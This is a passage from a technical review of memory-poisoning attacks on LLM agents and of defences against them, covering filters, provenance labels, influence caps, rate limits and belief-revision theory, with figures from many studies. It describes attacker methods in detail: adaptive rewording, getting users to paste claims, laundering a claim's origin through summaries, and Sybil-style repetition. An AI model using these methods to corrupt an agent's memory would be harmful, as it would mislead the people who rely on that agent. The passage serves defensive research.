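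CAPTURE's rate was lower because the rest of the history can provide evidence against a pasted claim. Pasted claims still made up about half of the attacks it missed. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found exploit the same weakness.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) examines other ways a claim can lose the record of its outside origin. The agent may summarise a web page in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat text from an untrusted source, or several planted items may appear to confirm one another. Louck used a program to check every state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. In that model, an attacker can always get past a filter that judges a memory by its content or by a record of how it was derived that such rewriting can erase.

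Louck proposes recording the origin of each item when the agent first receives it and passing that label on to everything derived from it. In tests on eight language models, this stopped all the attacks, while rewritten claims succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences. However, the guarantee covers only actions such as payments or changes to settings, and it assumes the labels are correct. A passage pasted in by the user would get the user's label, so recording origins reliably would not by itself solve the problem that Hossain and colleagues measured.

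### Attackers who adapt to the filter

In a harder test, Hossain and colleagues gave a simulated attacker CAPTURE's trained weights. The attacker wrote 32 versions of each claim, estimated how a local copy of the gate would treat them, and chose the most promising. Poisoning rose from 11.5% to 24.7% against CAPTURE and from 20.0% to 22.1% against the channel rule. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.9 points in CAPTURE's favour to 7.2 points in the channel rule's, so the test doesn't show which system is more secure here. CAPTURE's measurable advantage under this attack is that it follows genuine updates better.

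The attacker in the test could change only the wording, whereas the theorem assumes an attacker who can choose the timing and channel. This makes the test easy for the channel rule, which ignores wording. A real attacker who knew the rule would try to get users to paste the claim, and the rule failed against 43.6% of those attacks even without adaptation. Adaptive rewording raised the success of pasted claims against CAPTURE to 38.1%. Both systems would probably do worse against an attacker who could choose the channel, though getting users to paste a claim takes more effort than publishing it.

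Attackers have also defeated other defences against injected text by adapting to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), two defences that rely on special prompts let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of attacks found by an automated search. More tries also help the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest query budget.

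### Results outside the benchmark

The same program produced CAPTURE's training and test conversations, with only the language model changed, so CAPTURE may partly have learned patterns specific to that program. The benchmark is synthetic, and human annotators checked only 300 of its conversations. Small models (8 billion parameters) wrote the responses, and larger models may follow or ignore a stored claim at different rates.

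In one of three further checks by Hossain and colleagues, twelve outside testers wrote 240 attacks, knowing only that the target was a personalised memory system. These attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the channel rule. Both defences did somewhat worse than on the original attacks, but CAPTURE still did better than the channel rule.

In the second check, 40 people used an assistant over two to three weeks, and researchers later replayed the conversations with attacks added. Poisoning was 12% for CAPTURE and 15% for the channel rule, but with so few participants the uncertainty is larger than the gap. During the replay, CAPTURE's questions always received the participant's recorded answer, without mistakes, whereas real users might make some.

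The third check used HorizonBench, an independent benchmark with 360 simulated users whose preferences change over about six months. The channel rule produced correct belief updates in only 57% of cases, compared with 78% for CAPTURE and 79% for trusting recent input. This is good evidence that strict filtering handles honest preference changes less well outside D-PrefGuard too, though HorizonBench includes no attacks and so doesn't measure resistance to poisoning.

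### The same trade-off in other filters

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company. The test added 360 plainly worded false statements to a memory built from long chat histories. These made up 1.2% of the stored items but reduced accuracy on questions about the chats from 85.0% to 30.0%. A filter that had caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in a separate test rejected none of the false statements, because the wording of a statement about, for example, how many playlists a user has doesn't show whether the number is right.

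Aegis also ranks trusted sources higher when it retrieves memories. Its score is a weighted sum that includes similarity to the question, with weight w_s, and trust in the source, with weight w_t. The user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7 and outside text has 0. All else being equal, outside text comes out ahead when its advantage in similarity exceeds

$$\frac{w_t \times 0.7}{w_s}$$

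With the product's default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this threshold is 0.175. The false statements had a similarity advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, and the defence had no measurable effect. Changing the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity raised the threshold to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%.

But the new weights also shut out honest information. When the true answers came from outside sources and there was no attack, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the system retrieved no memories containing an answer. Karunanidhi measured only these two settings, so a value in between might do less harm. The reason not to rely on one is that an attacker's advantage in similarity is about as large as the ordinary differences between honest memories. The purchasing assistant learns about suppliers mostly from outside text,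 so the stricter setting would make its memory much less useful.

Some filters can score a falsehood higher than a truth. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that gave each new fact a trust score, based partly on whether the memory already contained the people and things it mentioned. The filter rejected none of 122 planted falsehoods, and only three after the researchers made repairs. Every falsehood used familiar names, but only 53% of the true answers did, so a falsehood could outscore a truth that was new to the system. In a later run, the filter rejected three claims but marked 123 stored ones as out of date, including true ones, and made the final answers less accurate.

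Khan and colleagues argue that the useful signal comes from comparing a new claim with the one it contradicts. In their most successful change, the memory system no longer selected one claim but passed both, with their sources, to the language models that answered the questions. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122. This works best when other evidence can settle a factual dispute. If two notes disagree about how much a company values quality, the model may have nothing else to check.

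Consistency checks have the same difficulty when a false claim comes with supporting text. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), one such check rejected at most 18% of false claims, depending on the model family. With one family, it rejected none and withheld a third of the true claims. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that more thorough checking can also reject valid memories, so it is not a reliable solution.

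### Claims spread over many inputs

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares single false records with false claims split across several records, each plausible by itself. Across ten language models, a consistency check before storage cut the attack success rate from 45.4% to 4.8% for single records, but only from 51.7% to 22.5% for split claims.

The same check barely reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks, from 94.4% to 93.7%. But the test Gao and colleagues used included no genuine updates that contradicted the agent's memory. A filter that rejected every such update could score just as well, so the result is little evidence of how often the check rejects genuine updates.

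Gradual poisoning similarly divides a change in preference into small steps. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, 21% of the attacks that succeeded against CAPTURE repeatedly asserted a small shift over many turns. Such attacks closely resemble a user gradually changing their mind, and the researchers do not claim to have solved the problem. The test conversations had at most 20 turns, with no more than 14 days between consecutive turns, so even these attacks were short compared with the 300 inputs in the purchasing example.

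If a filter accepted 5% of the seller's inputs throughout, the seller would need about 6,000 attempts to get 300 accepted. The campaign would take twenty times as long, but the price weight could still reach 0.5. The longer campaign would give the filter more evidence, but an honest shift towards quality would produce much the same record.

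## Limits on how much and how fast a source can change the memory

If a filter can't keep out all of the seller's inputs, the assistant can still limit how much they change its memory. A cap per input limits how far one message can move a stored value, and a cap per period limits the total movement in a day or a month, however many messages arrive. Both are rate limits, which only delay a patient attacker. An influence cap limits how much one source, or one class of sources, can contribute to the value. It can permanently prevent an attacker from reaching some goals, as long as honest information keeps arriving.

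### What a delay is worth

The purchasing assistant's acceptance radius and learning rate already limit each input to moving the price weight by at most 0.001. But a seller can send 300 inputs in an afternoon, enough to lower the weight from 0.8 to 0.5. With a cap of 0.001 per day, the same drop takes 300 days, even if the seller sends a thousand inputs a day.

The weight still reaches 0.5, so the cap only delays the bad purchases unless someone notices the change in time. Suppose an employee has a 10% chance each month of checking the weight and seeing that it is wrong. The chance of catching the change over ten months is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, compared with 10% for a campaign that finishes within a month.

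The cap delays genuine updates just as much. A company that wants a price weight of 0.5 also waits 300 days. At 0.0001 per day, either change would take more than eight years. The company could exempt changes that come through its own messages, but employees sometimes paste in text that a seller wrote. And if the cap counts movement in both directions, a seller whose input arrives first each day can use up that day's allowance and delay the company's corrections.

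Rate limits protect written notes even less, because an assistant that may rewrite only one sentence a day can still store the one sentence that determines an order.

### Why honest data creates a ceiling

The earlier figure of 300 inputs applies when the attacker supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov also analysed an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of it. Their learner, like the purchasing assistant, has a fixed window of n points.

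Each new input comes from the attacker with probability ν and from an honest source with probability 1 − ν. The attacker's best input is still one acceptance radius beyond the current average. Honest inputs scatter around the original value, so on average they lie at a displacement of 0. If the current displacement is D, an attacker's input pulls the average forward by 1/n, and an honest input pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected displacement therefore follows

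$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{1}{n}\Big[\nu - (1-\nu)\,E(D_i)\Big]$$

The forward push, ν, stays the same throughout. The backward pull grows with the displacement, because honest inputs lie farther and farther behind the average. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives

$$D_{max} = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

Solving the equation for every step shows that the expected displacement approaches this value from below and never exceeds it:

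$$E(D_i) = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

For the purchasing assistant, with a radius of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0.8, the ceilings are as follows.

| Attacker share | Highest expected displacement | Price weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 radii | 0.795 |
| 20% | 0.25 radii | 0.775 |
| 50% | 1 radius | 0.7 |
| 75% | 3 radii | 0.5 |
| 100% | No ceiling | Falls as far as the seller likes |

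If a learner never forgets, an attacker who controls all of its input needs exponentially more effort but can still eventually succeed. An attacker who controls only a limited share of the input can shift the learner only so far, regardless of effort.

The ceiling doesn't depend on the window size. At ν = 0.2, the weight approaches 0.775 whether n is 100 or 1,000, but it gets halfway there in 87 inputs if n = 100 and in about 870 if n = 1,000. A smaller learning rate therefore delays the damage, and a smaller attacker share reduces the eventual amount.

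The ceiling applies to the expected displacement, so a single run can exceed it by chance. Kloft and Laskov prove that this variation shrinks towards zero as the window and the number of inputs grow. The ceiling therefore protects an assistant with a window of 20 estimates less reliably than a web server with a window of 100,000 requests.

### When the learner rejects honest data

The derivation assumes that the learner accepts every honest input, however far the average has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and drop it in the next part of their analysis. In practice, the acceptance radius moves with the average, so the learner eventually rejects honest inputs.

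In the best case for the company, every honest estimate is exactly 0.8. The assistant accepts these estimates while the weight is at least 0.7. If the seller supplies more than half of the inputs, the weight drops below 0.7, and from then on the assistant rejects all the honest estimates. The seller's effective share becomes 100%, and the weight falls at full speed. The seller can therefore bring the weight down to 0.5 with slightly more than half of the inputs, rather than the 75% share in the table.

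The problem gets worse if honest estimates vary. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9. When the weight has fallen to 0.775, the assistant accepts inputs from 0.675 to 0.875, which excludes the top eighth of the honest estimates, the ones that would have pulled the weight back up the most.

The new balance point is easy to work out for this case. At a displacement of D radii, the assistant accepts a fraction 1 − D/2 of the honest estimates, and those lie D/2 behind the current average. The forward and backward forces balance when

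$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu} = \frac{D}{2}\left(1 - \frac{D}{2}\right)$$

The right side of the equation reaches its maximum of 1/4 at D = 1. A seller with a 10% share can move the weight 0.25 radii, more than twice the 0.11 radii that the simple formula allows. If the seller's share is above 20%, the equation has no solution and the weight keeps falling. If the honest estimates all lie within 0.05 of the original weight, none of them drops out until the weight has moved half a radius, and the simple formula's limit holds for shares up to a third.

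Kloft and Laskov restore a bound by watching the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest inputs that the learner rejects. If it rises above a limit α, the system stops learning for a time and loads a safe earlier state. With this halt in place, they prove (for honest data that is symmetric around the original average) that

$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For ν = 0.2 and α = 0.5%, the bound is 0.256 radii, almost the same as the original 0.25. For α = 2.5%, it is 0.28.

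The halt requires a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding incoming data back before the learner uses it, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to measure the rate. A busy website collects enough quickly. A purchasing assistant that receives ten honest estimates a day would wrongly reject only one every 20 days on average at a rate of 0.5%, so it would take months to notice that the rate had doubled.

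A sudden genuine change also causes rejections. If the company changes its preferred weight to 0.5, its new estimates all fall outside the radius and trigger the halt. Someone then has to decide whether the company or an attacker caused the halt.

### The limited-share experiment

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on the web requests and exploits from their earlier experiments. First they calculated how much of the traffic an attacker would need for each of the 20 exploits, given its distance from the acceptance boundary. Turning the ceiling formula round gives the critical share for a required displacement D:

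$$\nu_{crit} = \frac{D}{1+D}$$

The nearest exploit was 0.058 radii outside the boundary and so needed a share of 5.5%. The farthest was 0.179 radii outside and needed 15.2%.

They then simulated the attack with the farthest exploit, giving the attacker 5%, 10%, 14% or 16% of the traffic. The attack succeeded at 16% and fell short at 14%. An attacker with 14% of the traffic fails however long the campaign lasts. These results agree closely with the predicted threshold of 15.2%, though this is a small test because it fully simulated only one exploit.

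They also measured how much a small attack disturbs honest traffic, over 10,000 attack steps and ten runs for each share. Based on the results, they set the false-alarm limit at 0.5%, high enough that minor disturbances would not keep stopping the system.

Kloft and Laskov point out that generating 15% of a popular website's traffic could cost a criminal more than the attack is worth. Buying 15% of what a purchasing assistant reads about gloves would be much cheaper.

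### Measuring the attacker's share in an agent's memory

In an agent's memory, ν has to mean the attacker's share of the information about one subject, because honest facts about other subjects don't correct the manipulated one. The assistant may store thousands of honest facts about deliveries, invoices and travel, but none of them moves the weight on price back towards 0.8. If three new reviews mention glove prices this month and the seller wrote two of them, ν is 67% for that subject.

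False statements can make up a much smaller share of the memory than of the items the system retrieves. In Karunanidhi's test of the Aegis memory product, they were only 1.2% of the memory but 20% of the 15 items retrieved per question, because each question had three false statements of its own. One of those three ranked first every time.

Karunanidhi concludes that a memory system should cap how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, but has not built one. Unlike a penalty on untrusted text, a cap would leave some room for honest outside information. However, it would have to be very low to stop this attack. The false statements never made up more than three of the 15 retrieved sentences, so a 20% cap would have changed nothing. The ceiling formula doesn't apply to a model that reads 15 sentences and follows the one that best fits the question.

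Honest information also has to keep arriving. If only the attacker writes about a subject, ν is 1 and there is no ceiling. This is common for new suppliers, specialised products and preferences the user stated only once. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* reports that when a false claim had no competing claim in a memory shared by several agents, an agent that answered only from that memory repeated the claim 97 to 99% of the time.

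An influence cap can help here if the stored value counts as a source. Suppose each outside source can supply at most 5% of the total influence on the price weight. If only one seller is writing, the old value keeps at least 95% of the influence. However, an honest source can't teach the assistant much either, and on a new subject there is no old value to fall back on.

### When one source looks like many

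A cap per source works only if sources are hard to create. Otherwise, an attacker can get around it by creating many false identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. With a cap of 5%, one account can move the price weight by about 0.05 radii. Four accounts supply 20% and can move it 0.25 radii, and eleven supply more than half, which is enough to move it without limit.

Language models make this cheaper, because they can rewrite one review in a hundred different ways. It also happens without an attacker. An agent may send the same web page to several other agents and then treat their matching summaries as separate evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule can always detect this from the reports themselves. Suppose two reports say that a supplier is reliable, and each kind of report is right 70% of the time, with both answers equally likely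 beforehand. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the supplier is reliable is still 70%. If the reports are independent, it is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = 84.5\%$$

The reports look the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only their content must give the same answer in both. Any answer will be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of the cases.

Bara measured the effect with a small language model that read memos about invented companies and estimated their revenue. A method that treated reports on the same memo as independent became far too overconfident as reports were added. Its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report but only 26.3% of the time with 32. When a method accounted for which reports came from the same memo, its intervals contained the true revenue between 85.0% and 94.0% of the time. The two methods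 did equally well when 16 reports came from 16 different memos.

Counting reports from one memo as a single report would be slightly too strict, because a second reading can correct a mistake in the first. In Bara's model, m reports from one source are worth

$$m_{eff} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

independent reports, where ρ is the correlation between the reports' errors. With the value that Bara first estimated, ρ = 0.33, 32 reports are worth slightly less than three, and no number of them is worth more than about three. That estimate assumes that each reading makes its own mistakes. But the model tended to misread the same memo in the same way each time, and allowing for that raises ρ to about 0.81. By the same formula, any number of reports from one memo is then worth at most 1.2 independent ones.

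An influence cap should therefore apply to the original source, not to the account, agent or document that passes the information on. Grouping texts by similarity is a poor substitute for tracing them to their original source. In a further test by Bara, changing how the reports were written changed the number of groups that such a method found by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources changed it by only 0.04.

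The shared-memory benchmark showed the same difficulty with six agents that read, restated and stored one another's claims. A rule that removed near-duplicates and then required two independent sources admitted 12 to 31% of false claims, depending on the model, but only 5 to 13% of true ones. A true claim may also have only one original source, in which case the rule excludes it. Under a rule based on the declared type of source, agents that relied on the memory repeated false claims in 6 to 9% of tests, compared with 22 to 47% under the other rules that still let agents answer. But that rule also admitted false claims labelled as authoritative.

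### Capping trust by source

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a memory system in which an attacker gains nothing by repeating a claim through an untrusted source. For each fact, Nous stores the possible values and their probabilities, such as a 90% chance that the company's database is PostgreSQL and a 10% chance that it is MongoDB. A new claim changes these probabilities according to how reliable it is.

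Nous sets the reliability r to the lower of two scores. The source score depends on the channel, so a user's message scores higher than a web page. The content score depends on the wording, so "it's definitely MongoDB" scores higher than "I think it's MongoDB". An attacker controls the wording, and in Singh's test, false claims written in an authoritative style had an average content score of 0.96. Because Nous takes the lower score, confident wording can't raise a claim's reliability above its source score.

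When a fact has two possible values, each claim changes the odds in favour of the value it supports as follows:

**new odds = old odds × r/(1 − r)**

Suppose the two values start out equally likely, and four trusted reports with r = 0.9 support the true one. Each report multiplies the odds of the true value by 9, so they reach 6,561 to 1. Each false claim with r = 0.6 multiplies the odds of the false value by 1.5, so 22 such claims overturn the belief. At r = 0.5 the factor is 1, so repeating the claim has no effect. Below 0.5, each repetition makes the false value less likely.

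Singh simulated an attacker using a channel with a source score of 0.2 to try to change a belief supported by four trusted reports. Singh ran each case 400 times, and the table shows the share of attacks that changed the belief.

| Memory rule | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest claim | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
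| Trust confident wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nous | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Unlike the ν/(1 − ν) ceiling, this protection needs only the four trusted reports, not a steady supply of honest data. But Singh found that it holds only for source scores up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. The safe score also depends on how many values are possible, because the formula divides the remaining probability among the alternatives. With five possible values, the neutral point is 0.2, and a flood of claims from a source scored at 0.3 could succeed.

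Taken literally, the formula also allows a new attack. It counts a claim from a source with r = 0.2 as evidence against that claim, so an outsider could discredit a true belief by repeating it. Seven repetitions would outweigh the four trusted reports. Treating untrusted claims as neutral would prevent this.

The cap can make the memory less accurate for honest users. When true corrections came through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the test with the most contradictory information. The tests were synthetic, and every channel had the right score from the start. *Forget to Improve* (2026) provides some support from a different system, an agent memory for small devices. With 2 to 15 planted entries in memory, adding a term for each entry's origin cut their success rate from about 80% to zero. Some attacks succeeded again when the attacker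 could fake an entry's origin.

### Keeping the origin through a summary

Attacks on Nous succeeded 100% of the time when a trusted tool had read the attacker's false claim from an outside source, because Nous gave the claim the tool's high score. When Singh scored the claim by its original source, the success rate fell to zero, but Nous doesn't yet include a way to track origins through every tool.

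The same problem affects a numerical priority. Suppose the purchasing assistant gives outside inputs a tenth as much influence as the company's own inputs. For a seller with a 75% share, the ceiling falls from 3 radii to 0.3, and the price weight settles at 0.77. If a summary then records the seller's reviews as the company's own preference, the seller regains its full influence.

Language models routinely mislabel the source of text when they summarise it. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had models summarise outside text for later use, in tasks adapted from a standard security benchmark. In 95.8 to 100% of the attack cases, depending on the model, the summary presented outside text as the user's history or an established way of working. The model can't reliably correct this afterwards. According to Dash and colleagues, a basic weakness of language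 models is that they can't tell which source a statement came from once text from several sources is in the same context.

The software around the model therefore has to record each item's provenance, meaning which source it came from. Xu and colleagues propose that each claim in a summary should have no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. Because the rule applies to each claim separately, a sentence about gloves from a web review doesn't lower the authority of a delivery address the user supplied. The model that writes the summary can't change the provenance labels, and phrases such as "the user confirmed this" don't affect them. In their tests, no unauthorised high-risk actions went through when the labels were correct.

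Louck uses a similar rule and adds a way for outside information to gain authority. Two independent trusted parties, such as a company register and a bank, must support the same value, or the user must authorise the specific action. Claims from untrusted sources don't count, however many there are. The rule depends on someone correctly deciding which parties are independent.

Adding the source to the text of a memory is much less effective. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five language models a false note that Alice was an administrator and asked them to approve or refuse requests. With the bare statement, they approved 81% of requests. Adding "a user states" to the note left the rate at 79 to 81% on four of the models and lowered it to 47% on the fifth. Changing the note to say that Alice was "probably" an administrator lowered the rate much more, to between 0 and 40%.

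Summaries tend to remove that kind of caution. In Kwon's tests, two commercial memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, turned every tentative remark about Alice into a plain fact, while a system that stored the original words never did. In a memory like Nous, such a summary can raise both the source score and the content score of the same claim. Keeping the original wording would protect the content score from accidental changes, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who writes confidently from the start. Adding a second source, a staff directory that gave Alice's real level of access, restored correct decisions on all three models Kwon tested. But Kwon's directory was always right, and no such directory exists for many preferences, including how much a company cares about price.

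## Making established beliefs and priorities harder to overturn

An entrenchment threshold is the amount of evidence an agent needs before it may change an established belief or priority. A preference that the company has confirmed fifty times should have a higher threshold than one the assistant recorded yesterday, whereas a cap on influence treats the two alike.

### An ordering of beliefs

The idea of entrenchment comes from belief revision, a branch of logic that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs. Most work in the field builds on the AGM model, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The model represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences, including everything that follows from them. To revise K by a new sentence p, the agent first removes enough beliefs that K no longer implies "not p", and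 then adds p:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to remove. Suppose the purchasing assistant believes that the company has exactly one approved glove supplier and that the supplier is Alder. If it learns that Birch is approved, it has to give up one of the two beliefs. Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed in 1988 that an agent should rank its beliefs by entrenchment and give up the least entrenched first (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). If the one-supplier rule ranks higher, the assistant keeps it and concludes that Birch has replaced Alder.

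The ranking has to meet five conditions. One is that if p implies q, q must be at least as entrenched as p, because the agent can't drop q and keep p. Another is that only logical truths can have the top rank, so the agent could still give up any belief about the actual world.

None of this protects an agent from a false claim, because the ranking only determines which old beliefs to give up. The new claim is always accepted. If Birch's website states that both suppliers are approved, the assistant has to believe it and abandon the one-supplier rule, however entrenched that rule is. This requirement, called the success postulate, is the most controversial of the basic AGM postulates for revision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The ranking is also hard to obtain. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that the theory gives limited guidance on how to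 get one from users or data.

The original model also covers only a single revision. Afterwards the agent has new beliefs and needs a new ranking, which the postulates don't determine. Logicians have proposed many rules for updating the ranking and disagree widely about them. The choice of rule matters for gradual poisoning because an attacker may be able to change the ranking before changing any belief.

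*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) analyses several such rules. Each possible state of the world has an implausibility score, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the states that score 0. Under the simplest rule, when the agent receives a claim, it adds 1 to the score of every state in which the claim is false, then lowers all the scores equally so that the lowest is 0 again. For example, the state in which the company prefers cheap gloves might start at 0, and the state in which it prefers durable ones at 3.

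| Claims that the company prefers durable gloves | Score of "cheap" | Score of "durable" | What the assistant believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Cheap |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Cheap |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Cheap |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Durable |

After two claims, the old belief had lost two thirds of its lead, but someone who read only the list of beliefs would not notice any change. A belief with a lead of g reverses after g + 1 claims, so with this kind of entrenchment, the number of claims an attacker needs grows only linearly with the lead. Another rule, which Camargo considers a better match for AGM, would reverse the belief after the first claim.

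### Revision that can refuse a claim

In 1997 Makinson proposed screened revision, in which some beliefs form a protected core. The agent accepts a new sentence only if it is consistent with the core, and removes only beliefs outside the core to keep its beliefs consistent. Suppose the assistant's only core belief is that the company has exactly one approved glove supplier. It also believes that this supplier is Alder and that Alder delivers within two days.

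| New claim | Consistent with the core? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch are both approved | No | The assistant refuses it and changes nothing |
| Alder takes three weeks to deliver | Yes | The assistant drops the two-day delivery time |
| Birch is the approved supplier | Yes | The assistant drops Alder and keeps the one-supplier rule |

The screen blocks the first claim but accepts the last one, which helps Birch even more. Adding "Alder is the approved supplier" to the core would block the last claim too, but it would also prevent the company from ever changing its supplier the same way.

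Hansson, Fermé and colleagues studied a more general version in *Credibility Limited Revision* (2001). The agent revises its beliefs normally if the new sentence belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. They also changed the entrenchment ranking so that ordinary beliefs can reach the top, in which case the agent rejects anything that contradicts them. They proved that protecting a core of beliefs gives the same behaviour as excluding certain possible states of the world in advance. Whoever chooses the core therefore decides what the agent can never come to believe.

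In these models, an agent's state doesn't change when it rejects a claim, so the tenth repetition has no more effect than the first. This stops an attacker who relies on repetition, but it also prevents the agent from learning from repeated honest evidence against its core beliefs.

### Keeping observations apart from beliefs

*Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) describes SAGE-Mem, a memory system for agents that process both text and images. It first stores an observation as evidence, then promotes it to a belief only if it has enough independent support and doesn't conflict with other information. For example, a review claiming that cheap gloves tear would remain evidence until other sources supported it.

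Pandey planted unsupported content in long conversations and compared SAGE-Mem with MMA, a system with defenses only at retrieval. MMA wrote all of the planted content to memory, while SAGE-Mem wrote 0.4%. Planted content contaminated retrieval at a rate of 15.8% with MMA and in no observed cases with SAGE-Mem.

The protection came with a large drop in the completion of ordinary tasks under attack. The completion score was 0.655 with MMA and 0.418 with SAGE-Mem in the results on Pandey's project page. The abstract of *Before It Persists* gives 0.642 and 0.460, which is still a drop of more than a quarter. Another method in the comparison, RSum, did almost as well as SAGE-Mem, with 0.4% of planted content written, 0.8% contamination at retrieval and a completion score of 0.410. The test therefore doesn't show that the protection comes from the three conditions for promotion.

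SAGE-Mem did worse with agents that browse the web. Across five attacks, 25.5% of attempts reached memory. The contamination rate at retrieval was 56.4%, which can be higher because one stored item can turn up in many retrievals. A stricter policy for web content cut these rates to 3.7% and 36.9%, but it also cut the completion score from 0.198 to 0.095. A narrower policy, designed for attempts to overwrite an answer, blocked all 388 of them with almost no loss in performance. Defending against a known attack seems to reduce performance much less than demanding strong support for everything.

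### Layers that fade at different speeds

CAPTURE, the system that Hossain and colleagues built to separate honest change from manipulation, sorts beliefs about the user into three layers. The stable layer holds values that change over months, such as a general preference for cheap supplies. The contextual layer holds preferences tied to one project or subject, and the transient layer holds goals for a single session. Confidence in a belief declines according to

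$$\text{confidence} = c_0 \times \sigma \times e^{-\gamma t}$$

where c₀ is the confidence when CAPTURE stored the belief, σ is a learned factor between 0 and 1, t is the number of days since something last confirmed the belief, and γ is the decay rate. If σ stays the same, the rates have these effects:

| Where the belief is | Decay rate per day | Time to lose half its strength | Strength left after 9 days |
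|---|---|---|---|
| Stable layer | 0.01 | 69 days | 91% |
| Contextual layer | 0.1 | 7 days | 41% |
| Transient layer | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 1% |
| Quarantine | 0.135 | 5 days | 30% |

After a nine-day break, a stable belief is therefore still at almost full strength when a contradiction arrives, while passing remarks from the last session have nearly vanished. Hossain and colleagues fixed these rates after comparing several options. When they let the system learn the rates instead, all three moved towards 0.08, and the system followed fewer genuine updates.

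To overwrite a stable belief, CAPTURE requires two statements from the user in separate sessions or three in the same session. Its gate, which checks whether a claim is authentic, must give each statement a confidence of at least 0.80.

The layers can also hold claims that are true only in specific situations. If the company wants durable gloves for one building project, the assistant should store that preference for the project without changing the general one. In tests of this kind of change, CAPTURE narrowed the preference in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for a memory that replaces old claims with new ones.

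Quarantine keeps doubtful claims from affecting behaviour unless something corroborates them. CAPTURE hides a quarantined claim from retrieval and, if nothing corroborates it, drops it after about 14 days, when its strength has fallen to 15%. A corroborating statement must closely match the claim in meaning and scope, and it can't be in quarantine, so two doubtful claims can't confirm each other. Of the poisoning attempts that CAPTURE blocked, 58% ended with the claim expiring in quarantine.

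Hossain and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing one at a time.

| Part removed | Change in poisoning, from 11.5% | Change in adherence to genuine updates, from 83.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity gate | +22.0 points | −2.5 points |
| Information about the source | +14.0 points | −4.0 points |
| Separate layers | +3.3 points | −5.4 points |

The layers helped honest users more than they hindered attackers, and knowing where a claim came from gave about four times as much protection as the layers did. However, the experiment hardly tested the stable layer. The median gap between turns was eight hours, so most conversations probably lasted days or weeks, too short for a stable belief to fade much.

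### Priorities that nothing in memory can change

The strictest form of entrenchment keeps a priority outside the memory altogether. CAPTURE generates eight possible responses and chooses the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = 1.0 \times \text{usefulness} - 2.0 \times \text{risk}, \qquad \text{provided that risk} \le 0.35$$

Usefulness depends on what the memory records about the user, so a poisoned memory can make a response seem more useful. The risk estimate comes from a separate classifier that never reads the memory, and the risk limit of 0.35 is a constant in the program. Suppose a poisoned memory gives a harmful response a usefulness of 1.0 and the classifier gives it a risk of 0.4, while a harmless alternative has a usefulness of 0.15 and no risk. The harmful response scores higher, 0.2 against 0.15, but the limit excludes it. If all eight responses exceed the limit, CAPTURE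 refuses the request.

When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the success rate of attacks in the safety tests rose from 8.0% to 23.0%, but poisoning of ordinary preferences rose by only 1.0 point. Without the limit, the share of genuine updates that CAPTURE followed also rose by 4.0 points, and the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused fell from 9.0% to 4.8%.

A fixed limit thus restricts what the agent may do without protecting the beliefs behind its decisions. Expensive gloves aren't dangerous, so the seller's campaign to reduce the weight the agent gives to price would never trigger the safety limit. A fixed priority also preserves its designers' mistakes. Hossain and colleagues chose 0.35 to catch at least 95% of harmful responses in a set of test cases, and if that value is wrong for some company, the agent can't correct it through experience.

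### Repetition and early mistakes

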